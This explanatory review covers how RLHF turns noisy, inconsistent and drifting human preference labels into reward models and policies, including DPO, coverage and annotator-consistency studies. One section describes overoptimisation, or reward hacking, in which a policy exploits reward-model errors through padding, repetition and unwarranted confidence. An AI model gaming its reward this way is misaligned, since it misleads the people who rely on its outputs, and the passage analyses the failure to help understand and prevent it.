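# Learning rewards from noisy and changing human preferences in RLHF

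## How human choices become a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, especially language models, to produce outputs with qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. People compare pairs of outputs, a statistical model converts their choices into a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to earn more of that reward. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games and later to summarising text, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of today's "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. RLHF comes between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a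 program can check the result.

The human choices used in RLHF are imperfect evidence of what people want, because people misclick, judge too quickly, contradict themselves and change their minds. Following one comparison through the pipeline shows where these problems enter.

### One prompt, two responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The rejected response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The preferred response names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and recommends checking a recent source.

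A preference label records that a person preferred one response to another for the same prompt. It does not show whether the person chose the preferred response because it was correct, cautious or longer, or whether the choice was easy or close.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard way of using such labels. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Second, contractors ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels, to adjust the language model to score well on the reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of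 the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). To learn scores from choices, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

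P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This formula can be derived from a model of human judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who perceives the value of each option with some random disturbance and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the logistic formula.

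Training then looks for the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the reward under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice this means minimising a loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

| Reward gap (preferred minus rejected) | Probability of the observed label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
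| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

Suppose the untrained reward model gives both answers about the South African president the same score. The loss is 0.69, and training lowers it by raising the Ramaphosa answer's score and lowering the Zuma answer's. The strength of this push equals one minus the probability the model gives to the observed label. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 points higher, and 0.88 when it scores 2 points lower. This is sensible when the labels are right, but if someone clicked the wrong button, the mistaken label pushes hardest when the reward model had ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin.

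The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that if only this new layer is trained, training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probability and loss as scores of 103 and 101, because the gap is 2 in both cases. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, therefore does not change how well the reward model fits the labels. This means that a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and a higher score on one prompt than on another is not evidence of a better answer. As the next step shows, the choice of policy does not depend on these constants either.

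### From reward to policy

The policy is the model in training, seen as a distribution over responses: π(y|x) is the probability that it produces y when given x. Maximising the reward alone would drive it towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, however strange. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood after training on example answers:

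maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), over responses y that the policy itself produces.

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and β, the KL coefficient, is the weight on the penalty. Lambert reports that this penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt one can rewrite it as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

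π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so this distribution is the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor and changes nothing.

The smaller the coefficient β, the more the policy relies on the reward model being right. Suppose the two answers are the only ones possible. The reference policy gives the Zuma answer 60% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 40%, and the learned reward is higher for the Ramaphosa answer by 2. The best policy then gives the Ramaphosa answer 64% of the time with β = 2, 83% with β = 1, and 97% with β = 0.5.

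With real responses nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text. The standard pipeline gets round this by trial and error: it samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high scorers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

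r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The awkward last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. It is a constant of the kind that the Bradley-Terry model ignores, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)) − β · log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) ).

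DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels, with the policy serving as its own reward model. It makes the same assumptions about how people choose as training a separate reward model does, because it is the same maximum likelihood fit with the reward written in terms of the policy. A bad label that would have distorted the reward model therefore distorts the policy instead.

### Where the comparisons come from

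Offline training uses a fixed set of labels, gathered before the policy starts to change. The alternative is to collect labels during training. The current policy produces new responses, people compare them, and the reward model learns from the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues note that this cycle can repeat indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from the models fine-tuned on example answers and only some from later policies. Standard RLHF often mixes the two approaches. The policy generates new responses during training, but a reward model fitted to old labels scores them, so the sampling adds no new information about what people want.

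The key property is then coverage, the extent to which the data contain comparisons informative about the responses a given policy would produce. For example, a dataset of short factual answers has good coverage for a policy that gives such answers, but poor coverage once the policy starts writing long, flattering essays.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define coverage precisely for the case where the labelled responses come from the reference policy. They use the largest value of the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. If a policy gives half its answers in a form that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, the ratio is 500, and the data contain few examples of that form. Global coverage means that the ratio stays below some bound for every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within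 a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, which is a much weaker condition.

Their main result is that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, whereas local coverage can be enough for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. This is because DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to responses that nobody compared without raising the loss. Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises when the policy starts producing such responses. This result concerns guarantees, and the practical difference seems modest. Lambert describes DPO as slightly behind in controlled comparisons and holds that the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

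### What the likelihood takes for granted

Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood in this way rests on four assumptions that seldom appear in the loss itself.

- One reward function lies behind all the labels, whoever gave them.
- That function stays the same for as long as labels come in.
- The chance of an "error", a choice of the lower-reward response, depends only on the reward gap.
- Given the rewards, each label is independent of the others.

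The first is an idealisation. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

Mistakes break the third assumption, since a slip of the hand is as likely on an easy comparison as on a hard one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the error rate falls as the reward gap grows, reaching 0.7% at a gap of 5. Bounded rationality, which means failing to pick the best option because attention, foresight, knowledge or effort is limited, breaks the same assumption more systematically. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to judge without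 outside help. Preference drift, a change over time in the reward function that generates the labels, breaks the second assumption. Pooling old and new labels then produces a compromise that may match nobody's preference at any date.

It is harder to notice when labels are not independent. One person may label hundreds of pairs with the same habit, and a team may choose the next pairs to label based on earlier answers. A thousand such labels can carry far less information than a thousand independent ones, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals will overstate how well the reward is established.

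### Why optimisation makes errors worse

A reward model with small errors is often good enough to predict which of two ordinary responses a person would prefer. Those errors matter more when training a policy on its scores, because training selects for high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose a learned reward misjudges each of 100 equally good responses by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors roughly cancel across all 100, but the top-scoring response is overrated by about 2.5 on average. This overestimate comes from selecting the highest score, not from any change in the reward model.

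The KL penalty reduces how strongly training favors responses with overestimated rewards, but doesn't eliminate the effect. Suppose true quality and reward error are independent and normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formula for the best policy then implies that training raises the average learned reward by 2/β, of which 1/β is real improvement and 1/β is error. Lowering β increases both equally. True quality still rises in this mild case, but it can stall or fall when errors are larger among rare responses, which have the fewest labels.

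Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers have reproduced this pattern in experiments. Typical symptoms are padding, repetition and unwarranted confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot rule it out. Those comparisons come from the old distribution of responses, which the trained policy no longer produces.

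Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. In his account, an overoptimised policy does get better at the measured task, but the measure was never quite right. This seems correct for errors that come from wrong assumptions about how people choose, since those recur in every new batch of labels, but too pessimistic for errors that come from too little data, which more labels reduce.

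### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose 1,000 people compare responses A and B, and 500 choose each. The next person's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the estimate of the reward gap is precise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimate is 0, and a 95% confidence interval for the probability of preferring A runs from about 47% to 53%.

Now suppose one person compares C and D and chooses C. An exact 95% interval for the probability of preferring C runs from 2.5% to 100%. This single label is consistent with C being far better than D, equally good, or considerably worse.

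Uncertainty about C and D is mostly epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce uncertainty about the reward. The coin toss between A and B reflects randomness in people's choices, called aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels would not reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that measure reward uncertainty, separates the two using the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, only the choices are random. The reward is a fixed number, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic. Other researchers treat the reward itself as partly random. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for example, attributes aleatoric uncertainty in rewards to inconsistent labelling, and epistemic uncertainty to responses unlike those in the training data.

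This distinction matters for the policy. If A and B are known to be equally good, the policy can produce either without harm. With C and D, the maximum likelihood estimate is dangerous. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap widens, so a reward model free to score each response separately would push the gap towards infinity, and no positive value of β can restrain a policy trained on an infinite gap. In practice, the gaps stay finite because reward models generalize across similar responses and training stops early. But a point estimate of the reward still doesn't show whether a gap is based on a thousand labels or one.

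The narrow interval for A and B also depends on the choice model being right. An even split could come from 1,000 indifferent people, or from two groups of 500 with strong, opposite preferences. The fitted gap is 0 in both cases, with the same narrow interval around it.

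## How consistent people's preference labels are

One way to tell 1,000 indifferent people from two opposed groups of 500 is to ask everyone again. Indifferent people would change their answer about half the time, and committed people hardly ever. Preference datasets seldom allow this check, because the same person rarely judges the same pair twice. Researchers usually report how often two people agree, and many call whatever is missing from 100% "noise". The word then covers three different things:

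- Disagreement between people, when two people choose differently on the same pair. Both may be reporting exactly what they want.
- Inconsistency in one person, when somebody judges the same pair again and chooses differently. The cause may be carelessness, near-indifference or a change of mind.
- Demonstrated error, when a label contradicts an independent standard, such as a known correct answer.

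### Agreement between people

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, people picked the best of four texts, so random clicking would give 25% agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries, so random clicking would give 50%. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six language models' answers to 80 questions. The table compares the agreement rates from these three studies with those of Ouyang and colleagues, whose task was following instructions.

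| Task | Between whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four texts (2019) | Researchers | about 60% |
| Best of four texts (2019) | Researchers and hired labellers | 38% for sentiment, 46% for summaries |
| Pairs of summaries (2020) | Hired labellers | 72% |
| Pairs of summaries (2020) | Researchers | 73% |
| Following instructions (2022) | Labellers who supplied training data | 73% |
| Following instructions (2022) | Labellers who supplied none | 77% |
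| MT-Bench answers (2023) | Labellers, leaving out ties | 81% |
| MT-Bench answers (2023) | Labellers, counting ties | 63% |

Ouyang and colleagues screened the labellers who supplied training data but not the others, and the screened labellers did not agree with each other more often than the unscreened ones did. Labellers also often disagree in newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that labellers had diverging preferences on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in another dataset, HelpSteer2.

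How often people agree depends heavily on how close in quality the two options are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have corrected oversights or led the researchers to conform.

An agreement rate alone can't show why people disagree. Suppose everyone shares one reward function and every pair of responses has a reward gap of 1.65. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each person picks the higher-reward response 84% of the time, so two people agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Now suppose everyone knows which response is better but records the wrong one 16% of the time. Agreement is again 73%. A disagreement rate is also different from an error rate. In the second case, two people disagree 27%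 of the time although each is wrong only 16% of the time, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

### Where the "20–40% noisy" claim comes from

Papers on robust training often say that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy, usually citing *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites that paper and a 2013 paper on label noise in general.

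Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's judgement. They support the range with a table of rates from earlier papers, but only one row, 19–37% on MT-Bench, concerns human labels. Those rates were calculated by subtracting the 81% and 63% above from 100%, so they measure disagreement between two people, not disagreement with the ground truth. With the upper figure, a case where one person sees a tie and the other a narrow win also counts as noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowd workers, whereas the MT-Bench study describes its labellers as expert-level. If independent flips were the only cause of the 19% disagreement, each person's flip rate would be about 11%.

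The other rows give rates for AI judges and reward models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper about managing human annotators, says that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets, but its four sources for this claim are works that Gao and colleagues list for reward models.

Automated estimates vary too much to show how consistent people's preference labels are. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged labels only as potentially noisy. They also treat each response separately, so in a dataset of pairs such as HH-RLHF, a good response counts as rejected when the other response in its pair is better.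 This may account for some of the flags.

Labels can be shown to be wrong only when the task has a known answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the programmed reward for a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. Random guesses would contradict it half the time, so the annotators were probably judging something other than what the reward measures. Their labels count as errors only if the programmed reward is accepted as the standard.

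### How much random noise training can bear

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment that many papers quote. They fitted an 11-billion-parameter reward model to human labels and treated it as the "gold" standard, so that the correct labels would be known. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled the better response in each pair. The team then corrupted a chosen share of these labels before training the language model on the pairs with DPO. They measured the win rate as the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

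They corrupted labels in three ways: flipping them at random, drawing them from a Bradley-Terry model so that close pairs flipped more often, and adding random errors to the gold scores. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. Below 30% noise, each further 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though the trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise. Cao and colleagues repeat the "30-point drop" without mentioning that it applies only above 40% noise, close to the 50% at which labels become random.

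A standard statistical result helps to explain this shape. For close comparisons, estimating a preference from labels with flip rate ε takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as estimating it equally well from clean ones. The multiple is 6 at a flip rate of 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A large dataset can make up for a sixfold increase but not a hundredfold one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a similar tolerance for reward models on four datasets, where performance held up fairly well until 30–40% of labels were flipped.

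Gao and colleagues tried two remedies for corrupted labels. A stronger KL penalty did not help. Discarding pairs with a small gap in gold reward helped when the corruption fell mostly on such pairs, but not when it was uniform. The gold reward needed for this filter is not available in practice.

The experiment covers only two tasks and uses models that are small by today's standards. More importantly, none of the label corruptions favoured a particular kind of response. The results are reassuring about misclicks, but the experiment did not test the effect of biases that annotators share.

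### The same person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants should use stored information about a user, includes a small direct test of consistency. Ten people judged pairs of responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where their original preference had been slight. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 78%, and the range could be wider because the answers came from only ten people.

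The figure is still a useful baseline. Two people with the same preference who answered this inconsistently would agree with each other only 68% of the time, so agreement of around 70% between people does not necessarily mean that they want different things.

Asking annotators to review their labels may not catch many mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped four of each participant's choices, presenting the response the person had rejected as the one they had chosen. Of the 50 participants, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so failing to notice does not prove that they had no preference.

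In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express no preference at all. They borrow two terms from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever seems important at that moment.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240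 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the paired items are similar but not always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In more than half the pairs, the person was scoring a response that differed at least slightly, so a different score may have been justified. The rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, 55% of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs are inconsistent.

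The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of these pairs to be the same request in different words, and on those three, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. In the most striking case, one person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0.

The best evidence of inconsistency is a set of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected from PRISM, in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical response from the same model to an identical prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view. This classification depends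 on their own view of whether anybody could care about the content. Because they selected the cases for their differing scores, the cases can't be used to estimate how common such changes are.

### Why a bias in one direction does not average out

Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that the errors from inconsistent labeling do not cancel out, which makes the inconsistency matter more. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator by dividing the variance of the person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance in random selections of that person's scores. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did.

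Simulated panels of five annotators called a prompt harmful if most members rated it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does.

Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions. Suppose people are indifferent between responses A and B, but passing moods push some towards A and equally many towards B. With 10,000 labels, the share preferring A will probably be within one percentage point of 50%.

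Suppose people are normally split evenly between responses A and B, but a fifth of the labels come from people under some influence that makes them choose A 65% of the time. This example follows *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). As more labels are collected, the share preferring A approaches 53%, so extra data doesn't remove the bias. The fitted reward gap is 0.12 instead of 0. Training multiplies the odds of producing A over B by e^(0.12/β), which is a factor of 3.3 when the KL coefficient β is 0.1. Uniformly random flips are less harmful because they shrink a preference towards 50% without reversing it, and corrected losses can undo this when the flip rate is known.

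The inconsistency ratio may exaggerate the directional bias. Each theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so a person who distinguishes between them has more varied scores than one who rates everything near 100. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the measure itself. Comparing the two reactor prompts avoids this problem and also shows a shift shared across people, who rated one wording 80 on average and the other 65.

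Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models could account for all of these problems, for instance by giving each annotator a separate reliability or adding effects for particular items. They accept that such models exist, but argue that different failures need different treatment. A non-attitude contains nothing to learn, whereas a constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. Richer noise models do seem able to handle biases confined to some annotators or some wordings, because comparison with the others can reveal them. They can't handle a bias that everyone shares, because there are no unbiased labels to compare with.

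Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

None of this shows how much the inconsistency harms a trained system. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model with and without the inconsistent annotators, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. Better evidence on consistency would be cheap to collect. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

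### Changing one's mind about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session. The team shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared so that people would not recognise the repeats.

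The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When a comparison was repeated, they departed from their own most frequent answer 6–20% of the time on average. If everyone were equally unstable, two answers from the same person would match 68–89% of the time. The match rate for the least stable comparisons would then be similar to that in the three-day test described earlier.

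Some of the variation in consistency is explained by how difficult the comparisons were. People were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided. They also changed their answers more when the preferences fitted to their choices rated the two patients as nearly equal, as the Bradley-Terry model and other formal choice models predict. People who weighed more features were also less consistent.

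To look for changes beyond the six repeated comparisons, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The effect was statistically clear but weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

Models also predicted the choices of unstable people less accurately. The team divided people by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

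Some of this error is unavoidable. If somebody gives their less common answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the more common one will be wrong 20% of the time. But for the unstable group, errors also increased with the number of comparisons since training, and the increase was clear in three of four tests. Either preference drift or growing fatigue would cause such an increase, but constant noise would not.

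Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers must distinguish changed views from noise because the two call for opposite responses. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should give their later answers more weight. Or they may have been tired and taken shortcuts, in which case doing so would make matters worse, because their earlier answers were more careful. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

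Attrition limits how far the numbers generalise. The team recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, which would make the reported instability too low. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical decisions over several days. Doctors, or people followed for years, might change their minds more or less often.

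### Could strain push many annotators the same way?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one source of directional bias. Annotators who spend long periods under stress or reading distressing material may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The earlier example, in which an influence moved a preference from 50% to 53%, illustrates this effect with hypothetical numbers.

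Shared working conditions might also make annotators' labels less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. This correlation makes the average less precise, so the bias is harder to detect, but it does not create the bias.

This hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain alters preference labels. A warm, validating style in a finished model would not be good evidence either, because the company may have trained for that style deliberately.

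The hypothesis predicts that an annotator's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material, and that the effect is strong for prompts about crisis or loss and nearly absent for neutral questions. The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. The most direct test is whether the preference grows with exposure, but this requires records of what each annotator saw and when, which only the companies that collect the labels have.

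## Models of imperfectly rational choice

Haste, fatigue and inattention can affect how a person labels options without changing what the person wants. A choice model is a formula for how preferences produce labels. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, and its derivation shows what kind of labeling mistake it allows for.

### From Gumbel noise to the logistic rule

The derivation starts from Kaufmann and colleagues' account, in which a person picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The perceived value of response A is r(A) + g_A/α, where g_A is a random draw from the standard Gumbel distribution and α is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. The error g_A/α has a standard deviation of about 1.28/α, so a larger α means less noisy perception. Response B gets its own independent draw, g_B.

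The true reward gap is Δ = r(A) − r(B). The person picks A when g_B < g_A + αΔ. Deriving the probability of this choice takes three steps.

1. A standard Gumbel draw falls below a number t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). If g_A happens to equal t, the person therefore picks A with probability exp(−e^(−(t + αΔ))).
2. The density of g_A at t is e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all t gives ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−αΔ))) dt.
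3. Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−αΔ))) over positive u, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ)).

The result is σ(αΔ), the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap multiplied by α. When α = 0, the person chooses at random, and when α is large, the person almost always picks the better response. With more than two options, the same reasoning gives each option a probability proportional to e^(αr). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) notes that economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Researchers in robotics call a person who follows it "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational".

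The derivation requires the two errors to be independent, which is doubtful when the responses are similar. Someone who overrates one draft of an essay will probably overrate a second draft too, and the shared part of the error cancels when they compare the two. They therefore judge two drafts more reliably than two unrelated essays with the same gap in quality, so α differs between the two comparisons.

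### When α only rescales rewards and when it misorders them

Choice probabilities depend on α and Δ only through their product. A gap of 2 judged with α = 0.5 and a gap of 0.5 judged with α = 2 both give 73%, so we can't distinguish them however many labels we collect. Knox and colleagues therefore leave α out of most of their formulas, as nearly everyone does, and treat it as part of the reward's scale.

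This is harmless if α is the same for every question. Every learned gap is then α times the true one, so the gaps keep their order and proportions. The best policy depends on the learned gaps divided by the KL coefficient β, so halving α has the same effect as doubling β. A team that tunes β by trial and error therefore corrects for α without estimating it.

Problems arise when α varies by question. Suppose annotators compare response A with B and C with B, and a pooled fit sets α to 1 for every comparison.

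| Comparison | True gap | α | Share choosing the better response | Gap in the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| C over B | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |

The pooled fit gets the direction of each comparison right but reverses which gap is larger. Because both comparisons share response B, it also places C above A by 1, when A is really better by 1. More labels of the same two kinds would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate. Adding an equal number of direct comparisons of A with C, judged with α = 1, would restore the correct order, although A would lead by only about 0.5.

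This pattern could easily arise in practice. If A is more accurate than B and C is better formatted, annotators will see C's advantage at a glance and often miss A's. The fitted reward then gives too much weight to qualities that are easy to see.

Differences between annotators do less harm. Giving each annotator j a separate parameter changes the formula to

P(j prefers A to B) = σ(α_j · (r(A) − r(B))).

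If annotators receive pairs at random, the share choosing the better response still rises with the true gap, but large gaps are underestimated. With half the annotators at α = 0.2 and half at α = 2, true gaps of 1 and 3 are estimated as 0.92 and 1.53. The estimated ranking can be wrong when annotator skill varies with content, for instance when specialists label the medical questions and novices label the rest.

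Relative skill is also recoverable. If two annotators share a reward function, and one chooses A over B 73% of the time while the other does so 88% of the time, the second has twice the α of the first. Comparing annotators cannot distinguish a hard question from a small difference in reward, because both lower every annotator's percentage. Only other comparisons involving the same responses can help, as the comparison of A with C does above.

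### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Changing α keeps the assumption that people compare rewards. For tasks in which people watch short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual formula adds up the reward earned within each clip (its partial return) and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the agent's decisions in these clips instead of comparing rewards.

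The regret of an action is the amount by which it lowers the best total reward still attainable. In symbols it is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the best total attainable from situation s and Q*(s, a) is the best total attainable after taking action a there. A clip's regret is the sum over its actions, and the altered formula is

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. Two clips start from the same place. In the first, the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the second, it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of choices will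 favour the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested the two formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They first taught the participants what each event in a delivery game was worth in dollars, so the true reward was known. The regret formula predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. When labels were scarce, rewards learned with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with partial return. With larger training sets, both formulas always did. The evidence for this moderate advantage comes from one small grid of streets.

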